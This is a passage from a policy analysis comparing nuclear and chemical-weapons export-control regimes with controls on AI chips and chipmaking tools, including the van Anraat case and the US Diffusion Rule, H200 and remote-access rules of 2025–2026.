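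The rule would add little for EUV machines, because ASML has no competitor to undercut it. It would matter more for etching and deposition tools, where Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States compete with Tokyo Electron in Japan. If US officials refuse a sale that Japanese officials allow, the buyer may only be delayed.

Belfield argues that chip supply is easier to control than nuclear supply because fewer firms are involved. He cites earlier research that found between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer. Because those firms are in so few places, an agreement would need only a small group of active members.

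The comparison slightly overstates how much more concentrated the supply of chipmaking tools is than the supply of nuclear goods, because it compares the chipmaking tools with the fewest suppliers to ordinary industrial goods such as valves and lasers. Commercial uranium enrichment is the closer equivalent of EUV lithography, and it has only a handful of suppliers. Chipmaking tools are still the more concentrated of the two, since no nuclear supplier has a monopoly like ASML's.

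Concentration also changes the kind of cooperation that suppliers need. With 59 manufacturers, the main danger is that one outside the group will sell. EUV machines have a single manufacturer, licensed by the Dutch government, so a group that lost the Netherlands would lose control over them, whatever the other members did. This gives the Dutch more influence than most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have, and gives larger powers more reason to pressure them.

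### Dutch and Japanese controls

The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking tools in 2023 under existing powers. The Dutch government already required export licences for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. In June 2023 it issued the Regulation on Advanced Production Equipment for Semiconductors, which extended licensing to more tools, including some of ASML's deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which use longer wavelengths. The Dutch regulation relied on Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The EU itself cannot require its members to control chip technology.

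In the same year, Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking tool under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949.

The two governments could thus put a tool on a list as easily as the United States could, but their other powers were narrower. CSIS found the following differences as of early 2025.

| Type of control | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
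| Named buyers | Entity List, including Chinese chip and AI firms | None in export law; must use sanctions | List limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Use of unlisted goods | Covers advanced chip production in China | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent | No meaningful equivalent |

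The gaps matter most for goods that are not on a list. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker orders an ordinary pump for an advanced production line. US officials can require a licence because of who the buyer is or what the pump is for. Dutch officials would have struggled to do either unless they could connect the order to a weapon or a military user. CSIS attributes the differences only partly to legal powers. Allied governments could have listed more goods than they did, and their willingness to act and capacity to enforce the rules also mattered.

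The United States has used export controls on foreign-made goods to bring allies closer to its own policy. The December 2024 version of the foreign direct product rule covers certain foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chip. Chips made with American machines count as American-origin, so CSIS concludes that the definition includes effectively every chip in the world. A Dutch or Japanese tool with a single electronic controller could meet it. The two countries' exemption from the rule therefore gives them a strong reason to stay aligned with the United States. China pushes in the other direction, and its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that Dutch alignment with the United States would have consequences.

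Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also differ in power, but they start from guidelines that all of them have approved. The Netherlands and Japan have aligned their controls on chipmaking tools with those of the United States mainly through bargaining, in which the United States can threaten to regulate their companies. This may produce strict controls for a time, but it gives the Netherlands and Japan no agreed standard that they could hold the United States to.

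### Russia and the Wassenaar lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a supplier regime founded in 1996, already covers electronics. Its 42 member states apply its common control lists under their own laws. China is not a member, but Russia is, and it can block additions to the lists because every member must agree to them.

Even without a dispute, members can usually add items only once a year, and CSIS estimates that a new entry may take up to three years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many members imposed sanctions on it, including some aimed at its chip supply. The Russian delegation then had little reason to help those governments tighten their controls, and it objected to new entries. Proposals on advanced chipmaking equipment, AI chips and quantum computers failed, and members could agree only on minor changes.

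Governments can still control their own exports when Russia blocks a common list. The Netherlands and the United States adopted national rules, and others, including Britain and Canada, introduced similar controls on some of the blocked technologies in 2024. Diplomats call this informal coordination "Wassenaar minus one". It avoids the Russian objection but has no common procedure for settling disagreements.

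Even without Russia, the arrangement would be a poor fit for American controls on advanced chips. Its founding text provides that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states", and those controls have been aimed largely at China.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also decides by consensus, and its members include Russia and China. It still updated its dual-use control list in July 2025, and the Zangger Committee, to which both countries also belong, amended its own list that November. These changes are modest evidence of cooperation, since the committee's amendment relaxed a control, but they suggest that rivals can reach consensus if they want the same result. Russia, China and the United States all prefer that no more countries acquire nuclear weapons. China is the main target of chip restrictions, however, and no comparable common interest has yet brought it into a similar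 group for chips.

### Inspecting a chip factory

A nuclear supplier can make inspections a condition of sale because the IAEA can carry them out. The agency was founded in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT came into force. By the time the Zangger Committee published its list in 1974, the IAEA had a model agreement setting out what inspectors could do. AI has no such agency, and governments have not agreed on what an AI safeguard is. If the Dutch government required a buyer to be "under safeguards" today, the buyer would have no safeguards agreement to sign.

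Inspectors could do part of the job in chip factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that AI chip production needs fewer than 20 factories. Inspectors could use material accounting, as nuclear inspectors do, to check that a plant's closing stock equals its opening stock plus production, minus whatever has left the plant.

Suppose a factory and its packaging plant begin the year with 20,000 AI chips, finish 300,000 more, ship 290,000 and destroy 5,000 faulty ones. They should have 25,000 left. If inspectors count 22,000, 3,000 are missing. At 40 per cent of capacity, that many H100s would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over three months. Chips are easier to count than uranium in pipes and tanks, but inspectors would have to verify the production figures independently, because a factory could hide chips by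 reporting fewer than it made.

A condition attached only to lithography machines could help inspectors count chips at the factory, but not track them after they leave. Nuclear safeguards follow material through enrichment, fuel manufacture and the reactor, because someone could divert it at any stage. An equally complete system for chips would have to cover data centres, where inspectors would need some way to recognise a forbidden training run without reading the customer's data.

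Belfield proposes to fill the gap with an International AI Agency, which would set standards, monitor data centres and help spread the benefits of AI. A companion Secure Chips Agreement would make chip exports depend on the agency's findings. He expects the agency to grow gradually from the work of national AI safety institutes, as the IAEA's inspections grew from a limited start, and thinks it would more likely begin with US allies than with China. Such an agency could inspect most of the world's advanced chip factories but not China's, and a government that already makes its own chips has less to gain from the promise of foreign tools.

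Taiwan's diplomatic status would be a smaller obstacle to chip inspections than it might seem. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, but the agency has applied safeguards there for decades under an arrangement that involves the United States. A chip inspectorate could use a similar arrangement.

Suppliers can ask for checks before a new agency exists. In the 1950s the United States sent its own inspectors to reactors it had exported, and the IAEA later took over much of this work. The Dutch government could likewise require a factory to report its output of AI chips and admit inspectors from the Netherlands, or from several supplier states, as a condition of receiving a machine. The company that owns the factory would worry that inspectors might expose its customers' designs, and its government might object to foreign officials with a commercial interest in what they saw. The Netherlands would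 learn more about what its exports make possible, but other suppliers would have no common standard for judging the results.

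## Chemical weapons: the ban on assisting anyone and the control of ingredients

Nuclear suppliers work from lists of goods, under a treaty that lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its parties. In Article I(1)(d), each party also promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do anything the convention forbids its parties to do, including acquiring chemical weapons (text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists). By 2025, 193 states had accepted this duty.

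The word "anyone" covers recipients that Article 16 of the ILC Articles does not. Suppose a party's intelligence service gives an armed group the equipment to make sarin, a nerve agent. The group is not a state and has signed no treaty, so the service may not have assisted a wrongful act under Article 16. The party still breaks Article I(1)(d), because the convention forbids its parties to make sarin and the service has helped someone make it. The same is true if the recipient is a private company or the army of a state outside the convention. NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from the Indian authority that applies the treaty, describes the ban as covering aid to individuals, groups and other states.

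The ban binds governments, so Article VII covers private traders by requiring each party to make the forbidden acts a crime for everyone on its territory and for its own nationals anywhere. The convention leaves open what officials must know about a recipient's plans before their help counts as assistance. A government that approved a shipment in good faith would argue that nobody can assist a project without knowing about it.

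### Purpose, quantity and the three schedules

Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by name, because industry uses many dangerous chemicals and a chemist may invent a poison that is on no list. Under this *general purpose criterion*, every toxic chemical and every *precursor* (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical) counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

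Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make printing ink, textile dye and mustard gas. A drum of it is an industrial chemical in an ink factory but legally a chemical weapon in the stores of a mustard gas programme, and a government that knowingly sent it to the programme has transferred such a weapon. The legal definition does not cover the steel vessel in which the programme mixes its ingredients, so only the ban on assistance applies to the vessel's supplier. Chipmaking tools would be in a similar position to the vessel under an AI treaty.

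Three lists, called schedules, determine what companies must declare and where inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons look. They also limit trade with states outside the convention.

| Schedule | Chemicals | Examples | Exports to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | Forbidden |
| 2 | Significant risk, limited commercial production | Thiodiglycol | Forbidden since 2000 |
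| 3 | Large commercial production | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

For a Schedule 3 chemical, the importing government must certify that the buyer will use it only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. The certificate lists the quantity and the names of the end users. The general purpose criterion also covers chemicals that are on none of the schedules, so a state cannot avoid the ban by choosing an unlisted poison.

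The trade limits give governments a reason to join, since a country that stays out loses access to some industrial chemicals. A chip treaty could use the same incentive, but its drafters would have to make special provision for Taiwan. Otherwise a ban on trade with non-parties would stop ASML from supplying TSMC.

### Dutch chemicals and Iraqi gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, but international law did not ban their manufacture until the 1990s. Iraq broke the protocol in its war with Iran, which began in 1980. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using gas, and governments learned that it had bought ingredients through ordinary trade.

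Some of the sellers were Dutch. *Dutch state knew firms supplied Saddam's poison gas programme* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports on archive research by the investigative outlet Follow the Money. By 1984 Dutch army intelligence had satellite images of Iraqi gas factories and detailed lists of the chemicals Iraq was buying, and intelligence reports named the firms KBS Holland and Melchemie among the suppliers. American and Israeli officials repeatedly warned the Dutch government, which in some cases let shipments go ahead to protect intelligence sources.

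The Netherlands drew up a list of chemicals that would need an export licence. According to *Iraqi chemical weapons; Dutch government and companies partly responsible* (2007), a statement from the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, the list was cut from 21 chemicals to 11 under pressure from the trade minister, Frits Bolkestein. According to Gore-Langton, Bolkestein's reason was that Dutch firms would otherwise lose business to Belgian competitors.

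Bolkestein had identified a real problem, since a government that refuses a sale alone may lose the trade without depriving the buyer of anything. A shared list of controlled goods reduces that problem. In June 1985 Australia brought together 15 Western governments, including the Dutch and the Belgian, to compare their controls. They became the Australia Group, through which supplier countries coordinate their export controls without a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security now counts 42 countries and the European Union as participants. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands belong, but China and Russia do not.

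The trade continued at first despite the group's meetings. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed about 5,000 people. Gore-Langton reports that even after the attack, Dutch officials noted that firms were shipping tens of tonnes of a chemical that government experts thought Iraq would probably use to make poison gas.

### How the Australia Group works

Participants in the Australia Group control more than 60 chemical weapon precursors, according to EDAM (2012), a Turkish research centre. They also control biological agents and the equipment for making both kinds of weapon. The chemical equipment includes reaction vessels, pumps and valves with corrosion-resistant linings. A handbook for the group has pictures of these items so that customs officers can recognise them.

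Each government licenses its own exports. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), it should refuse to license the export of a listed item if it judges that the buyer intends it for a weapons programme or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Officials consider whether the stated use is plausible, what role any middlemen play, and whether the buyer has diverted goods before. Before approving the sale, they should also be satisfied about re-export, for instance by getting the buyer to promise to ask for the government's consent first.

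The guidelines cover some ways of getting around the lists. An exporter cannot avoid control by putting a listed part inside an unlisted machine if the part is the machine's principal element and the buyer could remove it. A company also should not be able to avoid control by exporting a whole plant designed to make a listed precursor.

A *catch-all control* is an end-use control on goods that are not on any control list. The exporter needs a licence if its government warns that the goods may be meant for chemical or biological weapons. If the exporter already knows this, it must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

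The group has a no-undercut rule, like that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for exports "essentially identical" to one that another participant has refused. For a chemical, this means the same substance going to the same consignee, so a buyer could try to evade the rule by ordering through a new front company. The rule also does not cover catch-all refusals. If Germany refuses to export an unlisted pump because it fears that the buyer makes nerve gas, Italy may approve the same pump without consulting Germany, although the guidelines encourage participants to tell each other about such refusals.

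The group's controls are voluntary, but its participants connect them to a legal duty. In a 2002 statement published by the Acronym Institute, they recalled that the weapons conventions oblige parties not to assist chemical or biological weapons production anywhere, and called national export controls central to meeting that obligation. On this view, a party that licensed precursors carelessly would risk breaching the conventions.

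### The prosecution of Frans van Anraat

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold thiodiglycol to Iraq. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he bought more than 1,100 tonnes of it in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 and supplied it through companies in several countries. Other sellers had stopped by the end of 1984, and from 1985 Iraq depended entirely on him for the chemical.

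He said he had expected Iraq to use the chemical for textiles. He had already sold yarn there, dealt with the oil ministry rather than the military, and had no special knowledge of chemistry. The judges rejected this defence, largely because he had hidden where the chemical was going. An expert witness also reported that investigators had found no factory in Iraq equipped to make printing ink or textile dye (Gerechtshof Den Haag 2015, a later civil judgment). The criminal courts concluded that he knew from 1986 at the latest that Iraq was turning his deliveries into mustard gas and would use it in the war (court's own summary in NJCM, *Supreme Court of The Netherlands*).

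The Court of Appeal in The Hague found that van Anraat was well aware that Iraq would use the gas "in the ordinary course of events", according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. This is close to the indirect intent that Milanovic proposes should be enough to make a state complicit. The judges assumed that van Anraat acted only for money, which did not excuse him.

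The judges convicted van Anraat as an accessory to war crimes in Iraq and Iran. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds, or even accepted a reasonable chance of one. The ICJ had reasoned similarly about Serbia's responsibility for Srebrenica a few months earlier. Van Anraat's final sentence was sixteen and a half years.

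Under Dutch law, an accessory's help does not have to be essential, as long as it promoted the crime or made it easier. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* reports that the presiding judge at the first trial rejected the argument that the attacks would have happened without the defendant. Chip exporters often make a similar argument about foreign competitors.

Prosecutors asked The Hague District Court to confiscate about €1.09 million, van Anraat's estimated profit on all the thiodiglycol he had sold. In December 2010 the court ruled that it could take only his profit on the thiodiglycol in bombs that Iraq had dropped in nine proven attacks. It ordered him to pay €3,493, according to the International Crimes Database, and prosecutors were still seeking more than €1 million in 2012. Liberties' *Dutch Businessman Must Pay Damages to Iraqi Victims of Mustard Gas* reports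 that a lower civil court awarded victims €25,000 each for non-financial harm and that van Anraat lost his appeal in 2015.

None of these courts ruled on the responsibility of the Dutch state, which was the prosecutor in the criminal case. The thiodiglycol came from the United States and Japan, so the case did not depend on a Dutch export licence. The judges also applied the older laws of war to one man's crimes, since the Chemical Weapons Convention did not yet exist when he made his deliveries. His conviction is therefore good authority on what a supplier must know to be guilty, but not on his government's obligations.

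The archive documents about KBS Holland and Melchemie show that government officials knew Iraq was making gas and who was selling the ingredients, which is far more than licensing officers usually know. But for sales that needed no licence, the officials' fault was inaction, which Article 16 traditionally does not cover. The foreign ministry told Follow the Money that export controls were then in their infancy and that officials had acted on the rules and information of the time. The point about the rules is fair, but the documents undermine the claim about information.

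Five Iranian victims sued the two companies, which have always said the chemicals were ingredients for pesticides, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch firms face legal action over Iraq mustard gas claims* (2023). On 29 September 2026 the appeal court in The Hague held that Melchemie, now called Otjiaha, was not liable, according to Drimble's *Hof* (2026). That ruling did not concern the state either.

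### A ban on assisting forbidden AI development

The existing ban already covers the supply of AI chips in one narrow case. A government that knowingly supplied processors to a group using a model to design a nerve agent would be assisting the development of chemical weapons, and Article I(1)(d) forbids assistance "in any way". For other dangers, states would need a new treaty. It could forbid each party to assist anyone, in any way, with prohibited AI development, and define that development in a separate article.

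States would first have to agree on what counts as dangerous AI. The founders of the Australia Group knew what they wanted to prevent, because the Geneva Protocol had banned poison gas sixty years earlier and Iraq was using it. Governments have no such agreement about AI. If a treaty banned assistance to "dangerous AI" without defining it, one licensing office could refuse every lithography machine while another approved them all, and both could claim to comply.

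The definition would also have to use something officials can check in advance, since they cannot tell whether a future model will escape its operators. For example, it could cover training above a fixed number of operations without an inspectorate's approval. Draft treaties propose similar bans.

Drafters of an AI treaty would also have to decide whether the ban binds every state equally. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on assisting anyone works because no party may have the weapons. If a treaty let the United States and China train models that other states could not, it would need a rule closer to the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help other states build a bomb. The states denied those models would have less reason to accept the treaty.

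Once the main ban is in place, a treaty could treat chips and chipmaking tools as controlled ingredients. AI chips and high-bandwidth memory would go on a schedule, and chipmaking tools would go on an equipment list like the Australia Group's. A server would count as a controlled item if AI chips were its principal element. A catch-all control would require a company selling ordinary cooling equipment to notify its government if it knew the customer was preparing a forbidden training run. Following Article VII, each state would also make it a crime for its nationals to assist such a run from abroad. A Dutch broker who bought chips in Taiwan and sold them through companies in other countries, much as van Anraat sold thiodiglycol, could then face trial in the Netherlands.

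### Estimating a buyer's legitimate needs

The general purpose criterion depends partly on quantity, which officials can check for many precursors. Suppose a country's textile printers use 3 kilograms of thiodiglycol per tonne of cloth and print 20,000 tonnes of cloth a year. They need 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. An order for 600 tonnes would last them ten years, so officials should ask what the rest is for. Investigators found no such industry in Iraq, so civilian demand could not explain van Anraat's deliveries.

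The same calculation is much less useful to officials for AI chips. Suppose a treaty forbids unapproved training above 10^26 operations, and a cloud company orders 100,000 H100s. It forecasts honestly that its customers will use all of them for translation, drug research and film effects. The company could still complete a forbidden run by turning its customers away for a month, since the chips would need only about 29 days at 40 per cent of capacity, or 8 per cent of a year. Afterwards the chips would still be in their racks, ready for lawful work. A chemical plant that turns thiodiglycol into mustard gas can no longer use it for ink, and inspectors can notice that it is missing.

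Legitimate demand for chips is also hard to estimate. A textile mill needs a roughly predictable amount of dye, but an AI company can nearly always find a lawful use for more computing power.

Officials can still use quantity to clear small buyers. A university with 500 H100s would need almost 16 years to reach 10^26 operations, so officials could approve its order quickly after checking that it was not one of many orders for the same site. For large buyers, a better comparison is phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War that industry now makes in enormous quantities for plastics. A small diverted share would be enough for a weapon, and officials can learn little about a factory's purpose from the total it buys or makes. This suggests treating AI chips like Schedule 3 chemicals, by allowing trade with more countries but requiring end-use certificates and inspecting what buyers do.

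Proving what a seller of AI chips knew would also be harder. Van Anraat's secrecy was strong evidence against him because Iraq had no dye industry that could have used the chemical. A trader who hides the destination of AI chips probably knows that he is evading export controls, but his customer may want the chips for an ordinary chatbot. A prosecutor would therefore need other evidence that the trader knew of a forbidden training run.

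## The US AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

The closest thing to a worldwide licensing system for AI chips was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the Diffusion Rule), which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Governments have never agreed on a schedule of AI chips like the ones for chemicals. The United States wrote the rule alone and mostly set duties for buyers, whereas the nuclear and chemical regimes start from duties that exporting states have accepted.

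BIS explained the rule in a preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces. US intelligence officials had assessed that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS also expected the models to benefit healthcare, education and food supply if vetted organisations ran them securely. It therefore wanted the chips to spread abroad under conditions it set.

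### Three groups of countries

The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. BIS would treat applications differently according to where the chips were going and where the buyer had its headquarters. Law firms such as Perkins Coie describe this as a tiered system.

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan were among the partners, so none of the other main supplier states faced a cap. Companies based in the tier could usually receive chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to anyone outside it without permission, or rent them to outsiders for training the largest closed models. BIS listed Taiwan as a "destination" and so avoided the question of its statehood, which the drafters of a treaty would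 have to address.

The third tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS applied a *presumption of denial* to them, meaning that officials refused an application unless the exporter gave a strong reason not to. The presumption also covered companies headquartered there, wherever they wanted to use the chips.

All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Brazil and some members of the European Union, such as Poland and Portugal. BIS would normally approve sales to each country until it reached a cap, and refuse sales after that.

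### The caps in H100s

BIS stated the caps in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The cap for a middle-tier country was 790,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulations, also gives the cap as 50,000 processors. Dividing by 15,800 converts the rule's other TPP limits to H100s.

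| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases in a year without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Middle-tier country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same country after giving the US assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Company approved for one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

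The country cap was too high to stop anyone from training a very capable model. A middle-tier country that gathered its 50,000 H100s in one place and ran them at 40 per cent of capacity would have reached the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about six days, and 10^26 in two months. The cap would mainly have limited how many such models the country could train and how many people could use them at once.

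To get the larger allowance, a government had to give the United States assurances. The Biden administration described these as arrangements to align export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. The list of governments that had given them was still blank when the rule came out.

### Conditions for data centres

A company could apply to become an approved operator, and chips sent to approved operators would not count towards the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Firms from the first tier could apply for approval almost worldwide, while other firms could apply for one country at a time. For companies from the middle tier, approval also depended on an arrangement between their government and the United States.

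Firms with worldwide approval had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the first tier and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American firms also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 in Brazil, more than all ordinary Brazilian buyers together could have imported under the cap. The rule would have allowed a good deal of computing power in middle-tier countries, but foreign companies would have owned much of it.

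To meet the security conditions, approved operators had to follow the standard the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. Their server halls could not have windows, and they needed either guards patrolling day and night or perimeter alarms with a response within 15 minutes. They also had to vet staff, protect shipments, account for their chips twice a year and let BIS check their records. An operator approved for a single country also had to list its customers and explain how it would verify that the chips had not been moved, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

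BIS also controlled *model weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy a model. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Approved operators needed permission to train such a model outside the first tier or for a company from outside it.

### Safety, theft and rivalry

Little of this dealt with the safety of the models. BIS did not require operators to test a model for dangerous abilities or to show that their staff could stop a training run, so the conditions did almost nothing about loss of control. They did more about misuse, requiring operators to prevent customers from using the chips for weapons of mass destruction, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses, and to keep records of how customers used the chips.

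Most of the security conditions were about preventing theft. That has some value for safety, since a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model. But BIS exempted weights that a developer chose to publish, so a company could lawfully have released to the public a model it had protected from theft.

Other conditions make sense mainly as part of US rivalry with China. Operators had to show that they did not depend on advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, and even foreign operators had to follow American limits on investment in China. Using a Chinese processor in a Brazilian data centre does not make the models trained there more dangerous, although officials might reasonably worry about hidden access to the equipment.

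Keeping the largest training runs in first-tier countries would have served both purposes, because those countries' governments were likely to cooperate with the United States in an emergency and the most valuable models would have stayed there. But it would not have stopped a careless laboratory in California or Osaka from continuing its work.

The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the bargain as access to advanced models and chips for those who accepted safety and security measures. Buyers would have received published limits for three years and an exemption for small orders. BIS said the three-year plan would give industry predictability while reducing the risk from the unchecked spread of the most advanced models. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes the rule as an attempt to balance keeping AI from strategic competitors against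 sharing its benefits within a US-designed system. But buyers had no vote on the conditions, and they had no right to future supplies because BIS set no allowances beyond 2027.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

Exporters were supposed to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that BIS would repeal it, would not enforce it in the meantime and would issue a replacement. Industry and US allies had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department said that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier. Ranking countries also exposes the United States to the charge of treating legally equal states unequally.

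The replacement was slow to arrive. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to White House reviewers on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. Miller & Chevalier noted that the Diffusion Rule was still in the federal regulations in mid-2026, though officials had promised not to enforce it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office decided that the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. BIS had suspended a worldwide system of chip controls by press release, without the submission to Congress that the law requires.

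### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on 15 January. BIS began deciding case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which it had previously refused by default.

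The 25 per cent works as a tariff. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the easier licensing policy appears to be tied to payment of that tariff when the chips enter the United States. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Shanghai therefore goes first to the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests a sample from the batch to confirm its performance. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from other countries, so exporters have little chance of avoiding the tariff.

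The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them. Its shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number it has shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could seek licences to ship 500,000 to China. Those chips would have a combined TPP of 500,000 × 15,800, or 7.9 billion, which is ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country such as Poland over three years.

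A few of the conditions concern misuse. The exporter must certify that the sale does not breach the controls on military uses, the Chinese buyer must screen remote users, and BIS wants a list of those from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other places. But BIS does not ask what the customer will train or how it will test it. Most of the conditions protect American supply and the American lead. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. That is a reasonable commercial and strategic argument, but it does not address concerns about dangerous models. The tariff does not address them either, because it does not reduce the harm that the chips sold can do.

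### The May 2026 guidance

From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply AI chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters began to ask whether the requirement had lapsed too.

On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it still applied. BIS told honest data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

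BIS would now consider a Chinese company's application to use H200s in a data centre in Shanghai, but would by default refuse an application to use the same chips in Malaysia. This was rather odd, since it is hard to see how the Malaysian data centre could be more dangerous. The company could also avoid both procedures by renting the chips from a Malaysian operator.

### Remote access and the rule of 19 November 2026

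BIS decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre outside China could therefore rent chips to Chinese customers who would have needed a licence to buy them.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. According to BIS's announcement (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work. The text uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout, as a recent executive order requires.

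Exporters now need a licence if they know that AI chips will go to a data centre that gives more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. At 40 per cent of capacity, these would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The licence requirement therefore applies well before a Chinese company can rent enough chips for the largest training runs. BIS decides these applications case by case.

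The duty continues after delivery. If a Thai operator buys chips for local banks and two years later wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, it must first get a licence. The same applies to an operator that bought the chips second-hand. This partly solves the problem of tenants changing while the chips stay in their racks, but BIS depends on foreign operators to know who owns their customers and to report the change.

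Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up computing power across *linked data centres*, meaning sites that share resources and work as one. If an operator rents 300 H100s to a Chinese company at each of three sites, each site provides about 4.7 million TPP and together they provide 14.2 million. The operator needs a licence only if the sites are linked. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but could easily run copies of a finished model at all ten. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the aggregation method are key issues on which industry should consider commenting.

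BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, because it considers them a lesser threat to national security. But these systems can also spread the election falsehoods that worry Coco and Dias. The exemption may also be hard to check, since an operator can switch the same chips from recommendations to training.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of their earlier arrangements contestable. The operators could fairly point out that BIS had twice told them that cloud computing was outside its rules.

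The control does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States, because BIS regulates exports. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Virginia would therefore not be covered, even though the no-harm rule applies most clearly to a training run on the supplying state's own territory.

### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that some Nvidia chips in deals with Megaspeed, a Chinese company, may have gone to China.

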